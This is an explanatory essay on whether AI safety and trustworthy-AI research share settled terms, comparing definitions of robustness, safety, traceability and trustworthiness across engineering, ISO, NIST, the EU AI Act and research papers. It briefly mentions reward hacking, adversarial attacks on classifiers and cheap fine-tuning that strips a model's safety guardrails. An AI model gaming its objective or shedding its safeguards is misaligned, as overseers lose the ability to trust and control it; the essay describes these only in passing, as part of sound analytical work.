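# Terminology in AI safety and trustworthy AI research: whether the field agrees on its terms, and whether it matters

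## The terms, the research communities and what a settled vocabulary would be

Researchers, companies, standards bodies and governments all ask for AI that is safe, robust, traceable, responsible and trustworthy. These words come from several older fields, and the same word often means something different in each. People who work on AI safety and trustworthy AI disagree about how much this matters. Some think loose terms lead to bad research and unenforceable rules, while others think they are normal in a young subject and would rather get on with the work.

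Suppose a hospital buys software that ranks patients for extra care, and its director announces: "The system is safe, robust, traceable and responsible."

A software engineer would probably hear a claim about malfunction. The FDA's *Glossary of Computer System Software Development Terminology*, drawn largely from older engineering standards, defines robustness as the degree to which software works correctly despite invalid inputs or stressful conditions, and safety as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury or damage. So the engineer would test the system with garbled patient records. "Traceable" would suggest that someone can follow each requirement to the code that implements it and the test that checks it. "Responsible" has no obvious engineering meaning.

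A security specialist thinks about an attacker. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines robustness as dependability with respect to external faults, including malicious ones. Its closest term to "traceable" is accountability, defined narrowly as keeping a reliable record of who performed an operation. In the hospital's case, such a record would show who changed a patient's score.

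An ethicist would want to know who gets hurt when the software works as designed. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) discusses software of this kind. Many US models choose patients for extra care by predicting what their care will cost, on the assumption that cost tracks need. But patients with poor access to care cost less than equally sick patients with good access, and Obermeyer and colleagues found that only 18% of the patients selected by one such model were Black. The engineer and the security specialist could still both have signed the director's sentence, because the software hadn't crashed and nobody had broken into it.

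An official might object to its grammar. In the five principles in the US Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2020), "responsible" describes personnel, who exercise judgment and care and remain answerable for the AI. "Traceable" also concerns staff, who must understand the technology and have auditable methods, data sources and documentation. On this reading, the hospital can be responsible but the software cannot. The department soon departed from this usage, however, calling for "responsible behavior, processes, and outcomes" in a May 2021 memo, *Implementing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Department of Defense* (2021).

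### Where the words came from

Engineers were arguing about this vocabulary decades before anyone spoke of trustworthy AI. In 1980 two professional bodies for computing set up a joint committee on "Fundamental Concepts and Terminology". Its members presented seven position papers in 1982, a synthesis in 1985 and a book in five languages in 1992. Avižienis and colleagues continued this work in a 2004 taxonomy, which defines safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment, and trust as "accepted dependence". They also compared dependability with "high confidence", "survivability" and "trustworthiness", concluded that all four had essentially the same goals, and complained about the confusing supply of purportedly new concepts.

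The research community called "AI safety" has a different origin, which Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the risk that machines far more capable than people could cause human extinction. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* then turned such worries into a technical agenda of five problems: negative side effects, reward hacking (a system scoring well by exploiting a flaw in its objective), scalable oversight, safe exploration and robustness to distributional shift. The last problem gave the engineers' word "robust" a newer sense. It concerns differences between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use, and the new data need not be invalid or hostile.

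According to the same account, AI ethics grew out of critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. Its researchers work on fairness, accountability and transparency in systems already in use. Where safety researchers tend to diagnose a badly specified objective, ethics researchers tend to see an institution reproducing old inequalities at scale, and ask whose objective it was. How far the term "AI safety" should cover both concerns is still disputed.

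The two groups do seem to work separately. Roytburg and Miller gathered 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. However, they sorted the papers by vocabulary, using hand-made lists of 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, so the figure cannot also be evidence that the communities use different terms. By the same keyword score, 51% of authors with at least two papers had drawn on both lists, which suggests the separation is only partial.

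Policy lists came last and drew their terms from all the research communities. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group, uses "trustworthy" as an umbrella word meaning lawful, ethical and robust. It puts safety under robustness and traceability under transparency. The Defense Department's 2020 list has no umbrella word. It makes traceability a separate principle and includes safety under "reliable".

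### Constructs, measurements and two kinds of dispute

Safety, robustness and fairness are what social scientists call constructs, abstract properties that nobody can observe directly. In Jacobs and Wallach, the standard example is socioeconomic status. A researcher may measure income in its place, and income is then the operationalisation of status. Every operationalisation carries assumptions. The simplest one here sets status equal to income and treats recorded income as free of error. It wrongly gives a low status score to an artist with a large inheritance and small earnings. In the hospital, need is the construct and cost is the operationalisation.

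Construct validity is how well a measurement captures the thing it is named after. Jacobs and Wallach stress that it is a matter of degree and divide it into seven aspects, from whether the numbers look plausible to what happens when people act on them. They argue that computer scientists tend to conflate a construct with its operationalisation, and so overlook the gap between them, where many harms begin. The framework has since spread beyond fairness research, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies it to language models used as judges.

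The other distinction comes from philosophy. Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some word means. His opening example, from William James, is a man who walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. People may disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel, but once they say what they mean by "go round", they have nothing left to argue about. Similarly, two researchers who accept the same test results could disagree about whether an image classifier is robust because one means that it stays accurate on scans from a new hospital and the other means that it withstands tiny changes chosen to fool it.

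A dispute is substantive if it remains after the parties agree on definitions, because they differ about facts, values or priorities. To tell substantive disputes from verbal ones, Chalmers proposes barring the disputed word and asking whether the parties can still state something they disagree about.

The dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, shows what this test can reveal. Angwin and colleagues found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones, and concluded that it was unfair. Northpointe, its developer, replied that it was fair because a high-risk rating meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Both can be right about the numbers. Suppose that 50 of 100 people in one group will be rearrested, and 20 of 100 in another. Suppose also that in each group the score flags 80% of the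 people who will be rearrested, and that 80% of its flags are correct. It then flags 50 people in the first group, 10 of them wrongly, and 20 in the second, 4 of them wrongly. It has therefore wrongly flagged 20% of the 50 people in the first group who will not be rearrested, but only 5% of the 80 in the second. Several researchers have proved that, short of perfect prediction, no score can equalise both quantities when the underlying rates differ.

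If the parties stopped using the word "fair", they could accept every figure and still disagree about which equality a court should insist on. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that the argument was about values, and that conducting it in mathematics hid the choice from the people it affected most. Defining terms would still have helped by showing what the COMPAS dispute was about, though it would not have ended it.

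Chalmers also describes merely verbal agreement, in which people accept the same sentence because they understand it differently. The hospital director's announcement could easily lead to this. For policy, this is arguably a worse problem than a verbal dispute, because people notice a dispute. Chalmers also accepts that some verbal disputes matter, including those in law and contracts and those over words such as "torture", whose connotations have effects of their own. A judge who must decide whether a product is "safe" under a statute, for example, cannot set the word aside.

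### When a term counts as settled

A term is settled to the extent that people state the same definition, apply it to the same cases and measure it in the same way. They may agree much more on one of these than on another.

Stated definitions of "robustness" in software engineering are fairly consistent. *Robustness (glossary)*, an entry in SEBoK, a reference work for systems engineers, gives a definition from a 2010 international standard that matches the FDA's almost word for word. It also lists two definitions from 2016, one of which requires a system to withstand external demands with no degradation or loss of function. Software that slows down under load but still returns correct answers arguably meets the 2010 definition but fails this stricter one.

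People can share a definition and still disagree about what it covers. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) screened 896 academic records, reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that most official definitions of "AI system" descend from the OECD's. Yet people still disagree about where a model ends and a system begins, and legal duties can depend on the answer. The facial-recognition company Clearview AI argued that its algorithm was a neutral component, separate from its database of face data, but regulators treated the two as one system that violated privacy. Sun and colleagues concede that differences in privacy law mainly explain why Clearview fared differently in different countries. The case therefore shows that the boundary can be disputed, but it is weak evidence that the dispute affected the outcomes.

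After 24 years of committee work in dependability engineering, Avižienis and colleagues could offer their definitions as a minimum consensus across specialities. In the same introduction, they wrote that no consensus had yet emerged on how to measure dependability and security. Measurement remained unsettled even though the field's technology was far more stable than AI's.

An unsettled term can still be useful. People often agree on how to apply a word they can't define. LawAI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* compares AI to the environment, where policy functions although nobody has fixed the boundaries of the term. Some terms may never settle. Fairness has had rival meanings for millennia, and Jacobs and Wallach ask only that researchers state which meaning they are measuring.

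### Definitions for building, studying and regulating

Part of the disagreement exists because definitions serve different purposes. Maas's 2023 review for LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, covers 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, from "strong AI" to "foundation model", and distinguishes three purposes. Technological definitions help researchers build AI by setting out the field's scope and goals. Sociotechnical definitions help scholars study AI's effects on the world, and include the people who make and maintain it. Regulatory definitions give lawmakers a basis for assigning duties. Maas mostly leaves out "responsible AI" and "trustworthy AI", which he treats as names for desirable kinds of system, so his totals are little guide to how many terms of that sort exist.

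In practice, these purposes call for different definitions. Krafft and colleagues, whose work Maas cites, found that AI researchers favour definitions based on technical function, while policymakers favour comparison with human performance. A legal definition must also meet requirements that a laboratory can ignore. The review lists precision, practicability, flexibility, ease of understanding, and a scope that is neither too broad nor too narrow. Courts often give a statutory term its ordinary meaning, whatever experts meant by it.

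Lawmakers who choose the wrong terms can miss their target, which Maas calls "governance misspecification". The Outer Space Treaty banned placing weapons of mass destruction "in orbit", and the Soviet Union developed a system that could send nuclear weapons through space without technically putting them in orbit. The treaty's wording was clear enough, but it was a poor proxy for what the drafters wanted to prevent, so precision alone would not have solved the problem. A term can therefore be settled among the people who build AI but not between them and the people who regulate it.

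### What kinds of evidence there are

Official definitions are the easiest evidence to compare. They show whether institutions define terms the same way, but little about what anyone does afterwards. Conceptual analysis can show whether a definition is coherent and whether a dispute is only about words, but not how many people are confused. Counting words across many papers and policies shows how a term spreads, but a thousand abstracts containing "robust" may use it in a dozen senses. Reviews of benchmarks and metrics give direct evidence of whether people measure the same thing under the same name.

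Surveys record how people say they understand a term, which may differ from how they use it at work. Researchers can test experimentally whether changing only the word changes people's judgments, though the results hold most securely for the wording and participants tested. It is harder to establish whether words affect budgets, research or enforcement. The closest evidence comes from governments or agencies changing an official term, but the new term usually comes with new leaders and priorities, which could have produced the same effects without it.

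## How standards bodies and laws define the terms

Most official definitions come from a few institutions. ISO and IEC, which publish international technical standards, have issued AI vocabularies that companies can choose to adopt. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The EU's AI Act of 2024 is binding law. European and American officials have also tried to merge their vocabularies in the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*. Its first edition (2023) prints European and American definitions next to an agreed one.

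The table covers four words from the hospital director's announcement and related policy documents. Its fourth column gives the wording that the European experts brought to the joint list.

| | ISO/IEC | NIST framework | European wording in the joint list | EU AI Act (high-risk systems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | TS 5723: keeps its level of performance under "a variety of circumstances". 22989 and TR 24029-1: under "any circumstances" | Same as TS 5723 | Technically robust for its context, and also robust "from a social perspective" | No definition. An "appropriate level" of robustness, and as much resilience as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies |
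| Traceable | TS 5723, under "accountability": actions lead back to one identifiable entity | Not among the listed characteristics | Someone can follow a data input through sampling, labelling, processing and decision | Automatic recording of events |
| Safe | TS 5723: under defined conditions, does not endanger life, health, property or the environment | Same as TS 5723 | Low risk of accidents, meaning unintended harm from a wrong objective, careless training or faulty implementation | No definition. "Risk" combines the probability and the severity of harm |
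| Trustworthy | 22989: meets stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way | Seven groups of characteristics, from "valid and reliable" to "fair" | Lawful, ethical and robust | No definition. A stated aim of the rules |

All the definitions of robustness require performance to hold up when conditions change. If a definition covers "any" circumstances, an engineer could never finish testing the hospital's software, and in practice would pick some circumstances and leave the rest out. The wording "a variety of" at least allows this openly, although it sets no minimum. To address the European phrase about a social perspective, the engineer would need to leave the laboratory, perhaps to see whether staff at a rural clinic record symptoms differently from staff at the teaching hospital that supplied the training data. The AI Act also requires providers of systems that keep learning in use to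 reduce the risk that biased outputs return as training data and reinforce the bias.

The definitions of traceability have much less in common. The European one covers data, so the engineer would document where each patient record came from and what happened to it. The American entry in the joint list, taken from a UN glossary for laboratories, covers the recorded history and location of an entity, such as a version of the software. It also gives a second sense, from measurement science, in which a result is traceable if an unbroken chain of comparisons links it to a reference standard.

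Article 12 of the AI Act requires something different. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) broke it into eight requirements and classed seven of them as duties to build and run a capability, mainly automatic logging. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk. A supplier with perfect records of its training data but no event log would fail Article 12, even though it would meet the joint list's agreed definition, which is the European one.

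The European experts took their wording for safety from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei and colleagues. It concerns how harm arises. Under this wording, the engineer would check whether the software pursues the right objective, and predicting cost instead of medical need would be an obvious failure. The ISO wording concerns dangerous outcomes whatever their cause. Under it, the engineer would first write down the conditions of use and then look for ways the system could hurt someone under those conditions, including an intruder changing a patient's score if the conditions allow for intruders. The ISO list of things to protect does not cover discrimination that harms neither health nor property. The final joint definition uses the ISO wording instead of the one from AI safety research.

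"Trustworthy" is the least settled of the four terms. NIST lists seven groups of characteristics: reliability for the intended purpose, safety, security and resilience, accountability and transparency, explainability and interpretability, privacy, and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias. The European wording starts with lawfulness, which NIST's list omits. An engineer following the European wording would probably seek legal advice first, while one following NIST would gather evidence for each of the seven groups.

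### How a standards body settles a definition

ISO's members are national standards bodies, one for each country. They nominate the experts who write a standard, typically from companies, universities, government agencies and consumer groups, and they vote on the result. A joint ISO and IEC committee has handled AI since 2017. A new standard normally goes through these steps:

1. A national body or an existing committee proposes the document. The committee's members vote on whether to start, and several of them must commit experts to the work.
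2. A working group of those experts writes a draft and revises it until they broadly agree.
3. The committee sends the draft to the national bodies for comment. The working group deals with the comments, and a disputed definition may go through more than one round.
4. The national bodies vote on a near-final draft over twelve weeks. It passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members approve and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative.
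5. If the text has changed in substance since that vote, the members hold a final yes-or-no ballot. ISO then publishes the standard and reviews it at least every five years.

This usually takes about three years, a long time in AI. ISO/IEC 22989, the main vocabulary, came out in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT. It has no single entry for "AI model", so readers have to combine its entries for "AI" and "model". It defines a model as a representation of some system, process or data. Sun and colleagues argue that this older sense fits poorly with today's language models, which do tasks and make decisions, and are not obviously representations of anything.

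Some ISO documents haven't been through the full procedure. TS 5723 is a technical specification, which committees use when a subject is still developing or when they can't yet agree on a full standard. NIST took its wordings for "robust" and "safe" from TS 5723, which has less formal agreement behind it than 22989. TR 24029-1, on the robustness of neural networks, is a technical report, which informs readers but sets no requirements.

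ISO also has a standard for writing definitions, ISO 704. As Sun and colleagues summarise it, a definition should name a concept's broader category and then the features that distinguish it from related concepts. It should leave out inessential features and should not simply list examples. The ISO definition of robustness follows this pattern by naming a category (an ability of a system) and a distinguishing feature (stable performance). But that feature has to separate robustness from some very similar concepts. In the joint list, a "reliable" system behaves as expected even for inputs unlike any in its training or testing, which many machine-learning researchers would call robustness.

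People also need access to a definition before they can agree to use it. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) point out that copyright restricts access to the standards, so researchers often rely on other definitions. Sun and colleagues had the same problem in their review and had to work from previews and excerpts of some ISO documents.

### The joint EU-US list

The joint list went through a much shorter process. Experts appointed by the two sides chose terms by asking whether each was essential to a risk-based approach to AI and whether defining it would advance cooperation. They then looked for existing definitions in policy documents, standards and research, and adopted, combined or rewrote them. If a legislature or another institution was still working on a term, they set it aside as "pending".

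The first edition defines 65 terms and lists 41 as pending. The two sides had agreed on a definition of "trustworthy AI", but "artificial intelligence", "risk", "harm" and "user" were still pending. "Validation" appears in both lists.

The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council sometimes reached agreement by including both sides' definitions. Its final entry for "trustworthy AI" lists the three European components and then NIST's seven groups, without explaining how they fit together or whether a system needs all ten. For "adversarial machine learning", the European entry described an input designed to fool a model, while the American entry described the practice of designing algorithms that resist attack. The first edition combined the two, but the second edition (2024) kept only the definition as a field of study.

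Before that second edition, a four-week public call for input in autumn 2023 drew 34 contributions, covering 41 of the 65 terms. The experts considered changes to 27 terms and amended 24. They also added 13, among them "prompt" and "confabulation", the list's preferred word for a language model's false but plausible statements. Four of the additions, including "deep fake" and "training data", match or nearly match entries on the earlier pending list. The experts based their definitions of those two terms on the AI Act, whose text was available by then.

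Some of the amendments made the vocabulary clearer. The first edition conflated "AI bias" with "harmful bias" by starting its definition of the first term with the second. The second edition defines bias as different treatment of different groups, and harmful bias as bias with unfair or otherwise negative effects. The definition of "trustworthy AI" gained a sentence about human rights and democratic values and kept its double list. The definitions of robustness, safety and traceability did not change.

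No contribution mentioned the other 24 terms, and the experts took this as evidence of an emerging consensus. That seems too generous, since there were 34 contributions in four weeks and silence could just as easily mean that nobody had a strong interest in how terms such as "scalability" were defined. The experts also removed comments on pending terms, which legislators were still arguing over.

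The second edition names only six experts, three of them from NIST. One of them, Gry Hasselbalch, wrote the book from which the first edition took its definition of "socio-technical system" and much of its definition of "human-centric AI". This isn't improper, since experts are appointed for their expertise, but a list by six people can't show how people on two continents use a word. The second edition came out with the Council's sixth ministerial meeting in April 2024, the last before the US administration changed in January 2025. The list still has some use as a reference, and Sun and colleagues, for example, cite its definition of "model".

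### Robustness without a definition

The joint list's experts could leave a difficult term pending, but the drafters of the AI Act needed the word "robustness" and used it without defining it. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, which include many used in healthcare, employment and law enforcement, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Tamponi and colleagues object that the article gives providers no parameters, metrics or thresholds for meeting this requirement.

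They argue that assessing robustness requires specifying which aspect of performance has to stay stable and which changes the system has to withstand. The answers depend on the use, the data and the type of model. A filter that selects videos for children should keep blocking harmful ones, even if it also blocks some harmless ones. A shop that wants to catch most shoplifters may accept more false alarms.

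To show how much the answers can differ, Tamponi and colleagues compare two published studies of medical image classifiers. Both used convolutional neural networks, a standard design for images, and measured how well the classifier separated positive from negative cases before and after a disturbance. In the first study, on kidney cancer in tissue slides, the researchers attacked the classifier with six methods of making small, deliberate changes to images, each at three strengths. In the second, on signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, the researchers trained the classifier on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. Each group could reasonably report on its classifier's "robustness", although neither had run the other's test.

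These two hand-picked studies show that the word permits very different tests, but not that a provider has chosen the wrong one or that a patient has been harmed as a result. The difference may also be appropriate. Tamponi and colleagues think that tests should vary with context, so a single stricter definition in the Act would not satisfy them. They would prefer general standards that set principles and terminology, more specific standards for each domain, and a regularly updated collection of recommended methods to which providers could contribute.

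The Act's wording also divides the subject differently from machine-learning research. Schnitzer and colleagues extracted 87 requirements from Articles 9 to 15 and derived 40 sources of AI risk from them. Their list has one entry for "lack of robustness" but several for cybersecurity, including poisoned training data and adversarial inputs. Researchers usually discuss adversarial inputs as a robustness problem. The requirements do not explicitly mention distribution shift, the problem in the tuberculosis study. A company that assigned "robustness" to its machine-learning team and "cybersecurity" to its security team could easily test for adversarial inputs twice or not at all.

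The same study measured how consistently people read the Act, which is rarely done. Four raters with backgrounds in AI engineering and research, all from one institution, used a shared codebook to decide whether each requirement addressed a process, a document or a risk specific to AI. Their agreement was 0.69, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was lowest for AI-specific risks, at 0.61, and one pair of raters reached only 0.46 on these. The raters had similar backgrounds and had practised together on 21 of the requirements, so a more mixed group might well agree less.

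A good defence of Article 15 is that European product laws commonly set general requirements and leave the technical detail to standards, which are easier to update. Schnitzer and colleagues read the lack of detail on accuracy and robustness as a legislative choice of this kind. A provider that follows a harmonised standard (one the EU has cited in its Official Journal) is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. As long as the standards exist, leaving a term open in the Act would do little harm.

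Most of the harmonised standards are still unfinished. The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for them in May 2023, and a joint committee known as JTC 21 took on the work. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated on 21 October 2026, CEN and CENELEC missed a deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025. The first harmonised standard, which covers quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, appeared in October 2026. The rest, including anything on robustness, were still in development.

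In 2026 the EU adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, to postpone the deadlines for companies, citing the missing standards as one of the reasons. The rules for high-risk systems in areas such as employment will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has mainly given itself more time.

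This delay of 12 to 16 months is the most concrete problem linked to the open terms, but it can't all be blamed on vocabulary. Committees also have to agree on tests, thresholds and procedures, and the 2026 law was also a response to slow preparations by national governments. The standards may also not be specific enough when they arrive. The Commission requested at least a range of technical options that providers can match to their system's purpose. Tamponi and colleagues found that the planned work on robustness was still mostly general and dealt almost entirely with neural networks.

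The duties do not yet apply, so no regulator has had to decide whether a high-risk system is robust enough under Article 15. Companies' testing methods and what inspectors accept may turn out to be either more or less uniform than the official texts.

### Where a model ends and a system begins

The AI Act gives providers of high-risk AI systems different duties from providers of general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, so the boundary between an "AI model" and an "AI system" matters in law. According to a recital in the Act, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system, but the Act does not define "AI model".

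Most official definitions of "AI system" come from the OECD's wording. Sun and colleagues traced that wording back to a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, and found that the meaning of "model" had changed along the way. In 2019, the OECD described a model as a representation of a system's environment, and a separate component, the "operational logic", turned inputs into outputs. In 2022, the OECD merged the two under the name "AI model". Its diagram put the model where the operational logic had been, but its text still described the model as a representation. By 2024, the OECD described a model in five ways within a single document, including as a component, a representation and a function from inputs to outputs. International bodies can therefore copy from the same source and still lack a stable meaning for "model". The OECD did not write its definition to allocate liability, and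 said it had deliberately left that question aside.

Companies also use terms inconsistently. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 but a "system card" for GPT-4, and Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro also covers product-level safety filters.

Sun and colleagues propose that, for today's neural networks, "model" should mean the trained parameters and the architecture needed to use them. Everything else belongs to the system. Suppose a company turns another firm's language model into an assistant for hospital staff. It writes standing instructions, connects a database of treatment guidelines, and trains an adapter (a small set of extra parameters that adjusts the model's behaviour). Under this definition, the adapter changes the model, but the instructions and the database change only the system.

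It is less clear whether the company has now become the provider of a new model. Hacker and Holweg, whose proposal Sun and colleagues discuss, would treat the instructions, the database and minor fine-tuning as insubstantial changes. The Commission's guidelines instead suggest that a modification may create a new model if it uses a third of the computing power of the original training. A small adapter would normally use far less. But fine-tuning that takes little computing power can remove a model's safety guardrails, so the test could miss a change that matters a great deal to patients.

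Sun and colleagues accept that their definition settles what the model is but not when a modified one counts as new. It also leaves other hard cases, such as a filter that blocks dangerous answers. Whether the filter is part of the model depends on whether it contains trained parameters. They describe their definition as extensional, meaning that it lists what falls under the term, although they had earlier cited ISO 704's rule against such definitions. They defend the choice as practical, arguing that a non-specialist can apply a list more easily than an abstract principle.

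The court and regulatory cases that Sun and colleagues collected are weaker evidence of harm than the puzzle about adapters. In September 2025, a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a companion app built on another company's language model, of producing obscene material for profit. The developers argued that the model could already generate sexual content and that their app merely exposed this ability. The court looked instead at how they had changed the instructions, set the safety constraints and designed the interactions. Sun and colleagues conclude that their definitions would have led to the same result, so the court did not need those definitions to reach it.

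In 2023, the Italian data protection authority temporarily restricted ChatGPT. Its order applied to the service, but part of the complaint concerned personal data used to train the underlying model, and that model was still in use when the service returned. The authority knew whom to address because OpenAI provided both the model and the service. If a different company had run the service, it could have added notices and privacy controls, but it could not have removed anything from the model's parameters.

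## What "robust", "traceable", "responsible" and "safe" mean when spelled out

An official definition can look complete without giving a tester enough detail to start work. Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to identify what a person who calls a system, for example, "robust" must also specify before anyone could show the claim to be false.

### Robust

The strictest common definition concerns a single input. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Testing*, call a model h locally robust at an input x, for a chosen distance δ, if

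h(x′) = h(x) for every input x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ δ.

In words, the model gives the same answer for x and every input within distance δ of it. If the model finds a fracture in an X-ray, it must also find one in every image within distance δ of that X-ray.

Someone still has to choose δ and a way of measuring distance. One measure counts the pixels that differ, another takes the largest change to any single pixel, and a third is straight-line distance. A white sticker on the dark corner of an X-ray is a small change by the first measure, because it covers few pixels, but close to the largest possible change by the second. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from the aviation, rail and car industries, concludes that such measures are the analyst's choices and "not intrinsic properties of the world".

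When the definition is extended beyond one input, "global" robustness can mean different things. Zhang and colleagues call a model globally robust if its output changes by no more than some limit around every input. Delseny and colleagues use "global" for robustness to several deviations at once, which may include changes to the model's design and settings.

Researchers mostly study robustness to noise, to distribution shift or to attack, and each calls for a different test. Noise is accidental corruption, such as blur from a damaged sensor. *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness* (Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen, 2021) measures robustness to noise as the probability that a random disturbance leaves the model's answer unchanged. Under distribution shift, such as a move to a second hospital with different patients, there may be no original image to compare with, so testers usually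 compare accuracy on two sets of images. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) gives the example of a model for diabetic eye disease that had performed as well as specialists during training but, in a field study in Thailand, could not grade many of the images because the lighting was poor. An attacker looks for the worst change available, so the formula for local robustness covers every nearby input, not just most of them.

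The boundaries between these categories are also unsettled. Tamponi and colleagues treat "distribution shift" as another name for robustness to natural changes, while *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) also applies the term to changes caused by attackers. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) lists noise separately from distribution shift, yet includes degraded image quality under shift. Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues reviewed 380 papers in *A.I. Robustness* (2022) and concluded that the notion of robustness was "ill-defined". The general definition they took from the literature concerns errors in a model's parameters and doesn't mention inputs. Even "performance", which is supposed to stay stable, could mean accuracy, precision, running time or robustness itself.

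Freiesleben and Grote propose a structure that fits most of these uses. A complete claim has a target (what must stay stable), a modifier (what changes), a domain (which changes count) and a tolerance (how far the target may move). Formally, a target T is robust to a modifier M, over a domain D and with tolerance α, if

d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α for every m in D.

Here d measures the change in the target, and "do" means that someone sets M to m, as in an experiment. For example, a hospital might require that a classifier's accuracy change by no more than five percentage points when the images come from any of four named scanners.

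The structure also fits cases that have little to do with image quality. The target can be a model's explanation for its answer. The modifier can be people's reaction to the model, as when loan applicants learn which small transactions raise their credit score. Different users need different kinds of robustness. An epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus, for example, may need a model that is robust to changes in people's behaviour but not to attacks.

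Freiesleben and Grote argue on this basis that robustness is one concept rather than a collection of loosely related phenomena. The claims do share a form, but a buyer can still learn almost nothing about one from evidence for another. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly argues that success under one combination of conditions does not show that a system that learns by trial and error is robust under untested combinations.

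Whether a system counts as robust can depend on the details, as an invented example shows. A classifier sorts 1,000 X-rays into "fracture" and "no fracture" and gets 950 right. It gets 930 right after testers add noise, and 310 right when an attacker alters the original images within an agreed distance. On 1,000 images from a new hospital, it gets 780 right. Suppose the hospital will accept a drop of up to five percentage points. Zhang and colleagues measure robustness as correctness before a disturbance minus correctness after it, so a lower number is better. The first three rows below use this measure.

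| Definition of "robust" | What the invented classifier does | Robust? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls by at most five points under noise | Falls from 95% to 93% | Yes |
| Accuracy falls by at most five points at a new hospital | Falls from 95% to 78% | No |
| Accuracy falls by at most five points under attack | Falls from 95% to 31% | No |
| The average fall is at most five points, counting noise as 90% of cases and the new hospital as 10% | Falls by 3.5 points on average | Yes |
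| At most 5% of answers change under noise | Between 20 and 120 answers change | Unknown |
| No attack within the agreed distance changes any answer | At least 640 answers change | No |
| No degradation at all, as in one systems-engineering definition | Makes 20 more errors under noise alone | No |
| Performance holds under "any circumstances", as in ISO's vocabulary | Fails at the new hospital and under attack | No |

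The supplier could advertise this classifier as robust and a competitor could deny it without either making a false claim. The average in the fourth row is especially easy to manipulate, because whoever chooses the weights can obscure a serious failure by giving more weight to a common but harmless disturbance. The attack figure depends on the attacker as well as the classifier. Tibo and colleagues therefore treat an attack's success rate as only an approximate measure of robustness, because a better attack might find more errors.

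The answer in the fifth row is "unknown" because a fall in accuracy doesn't show how many answers the noise changed. The noise might have turned 20 right answers wrong and changed nothing else, or it might have turned 70 right answers wrong and all 50 wrong answers right. Accuracy would be 93% either way, but the classifier would be much less stable in the second case. Tibo and colleagues count only stability as robustness, and they prove that it limits how far accuracy can fall. For example, if 98% of answers stay the same under noise, and the noise doesn't alter the true diagnosis, accuracy can fall by at most two points, but a two-point fall doesn't show that 98% of answers stayed the same.

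If the two are separated, a classifier that answers "no fracture" to every image is maximally robust even though it misses every broken bone, a consequence Tibo and colleagues accept. Measuring the drop in accuracy doesn't exclude this classifier either. If half the patients at both hospitals have fractures, it gets 50% right at each, so its accuracy doesn't drop. Freiesleben and Grote hold that robustness presupposes good performance on data like the training data, which would rule out the classifier, but their formula doesn't include that condition. *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* objects to relying on accuracy at all and proposes a different measure, so researchers haven't settled the question. A hospital can avoid the problem by requiring both a minimum accuracy and a maximum drop in accuracy.

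Language models can show a less obvious version of the same fault. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) studied how models respond to scepticism about science. Two models, Qwen and Mistral, held their position. Qwen represented the scepticism internally and countered it, while Mistral didn't clearly register it. Mistral did start to react when the pressure was sustained or the subject changed, so the first test would have been a misleading guide to its later behaviour.

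*Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer, 2026) shows that if realistic images form a continuous space, only a classifier that always gives the same answer can be locally robust at every realistic image, with the same distance everywhere. Suppose a classifier met this requirement but labeled one image "fracture" and another "no fracture". A chain of realistic images would connect the two, with each step shorter than the required distance. Robustness at each image would force the next to have the same label, so the last image would also have to be labeled "fracture", contradicting its "no fracture" label.

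The proof doesn't apply if realistic images form separate clusters with wide gaps between them. Hornischer also proves a more general result that doesn't require a continuous space but makes further assumptions about what trustworthy behaviour involves. A definition could let the required distance vary from image to image, but Hornischer considers this too weak, since the distance might be tiny where robustness matters, and thinks a probabilistic definition is a more promising start. We probably shouldn't require a useful classifier to be robust at a fixed distance around every possible input.

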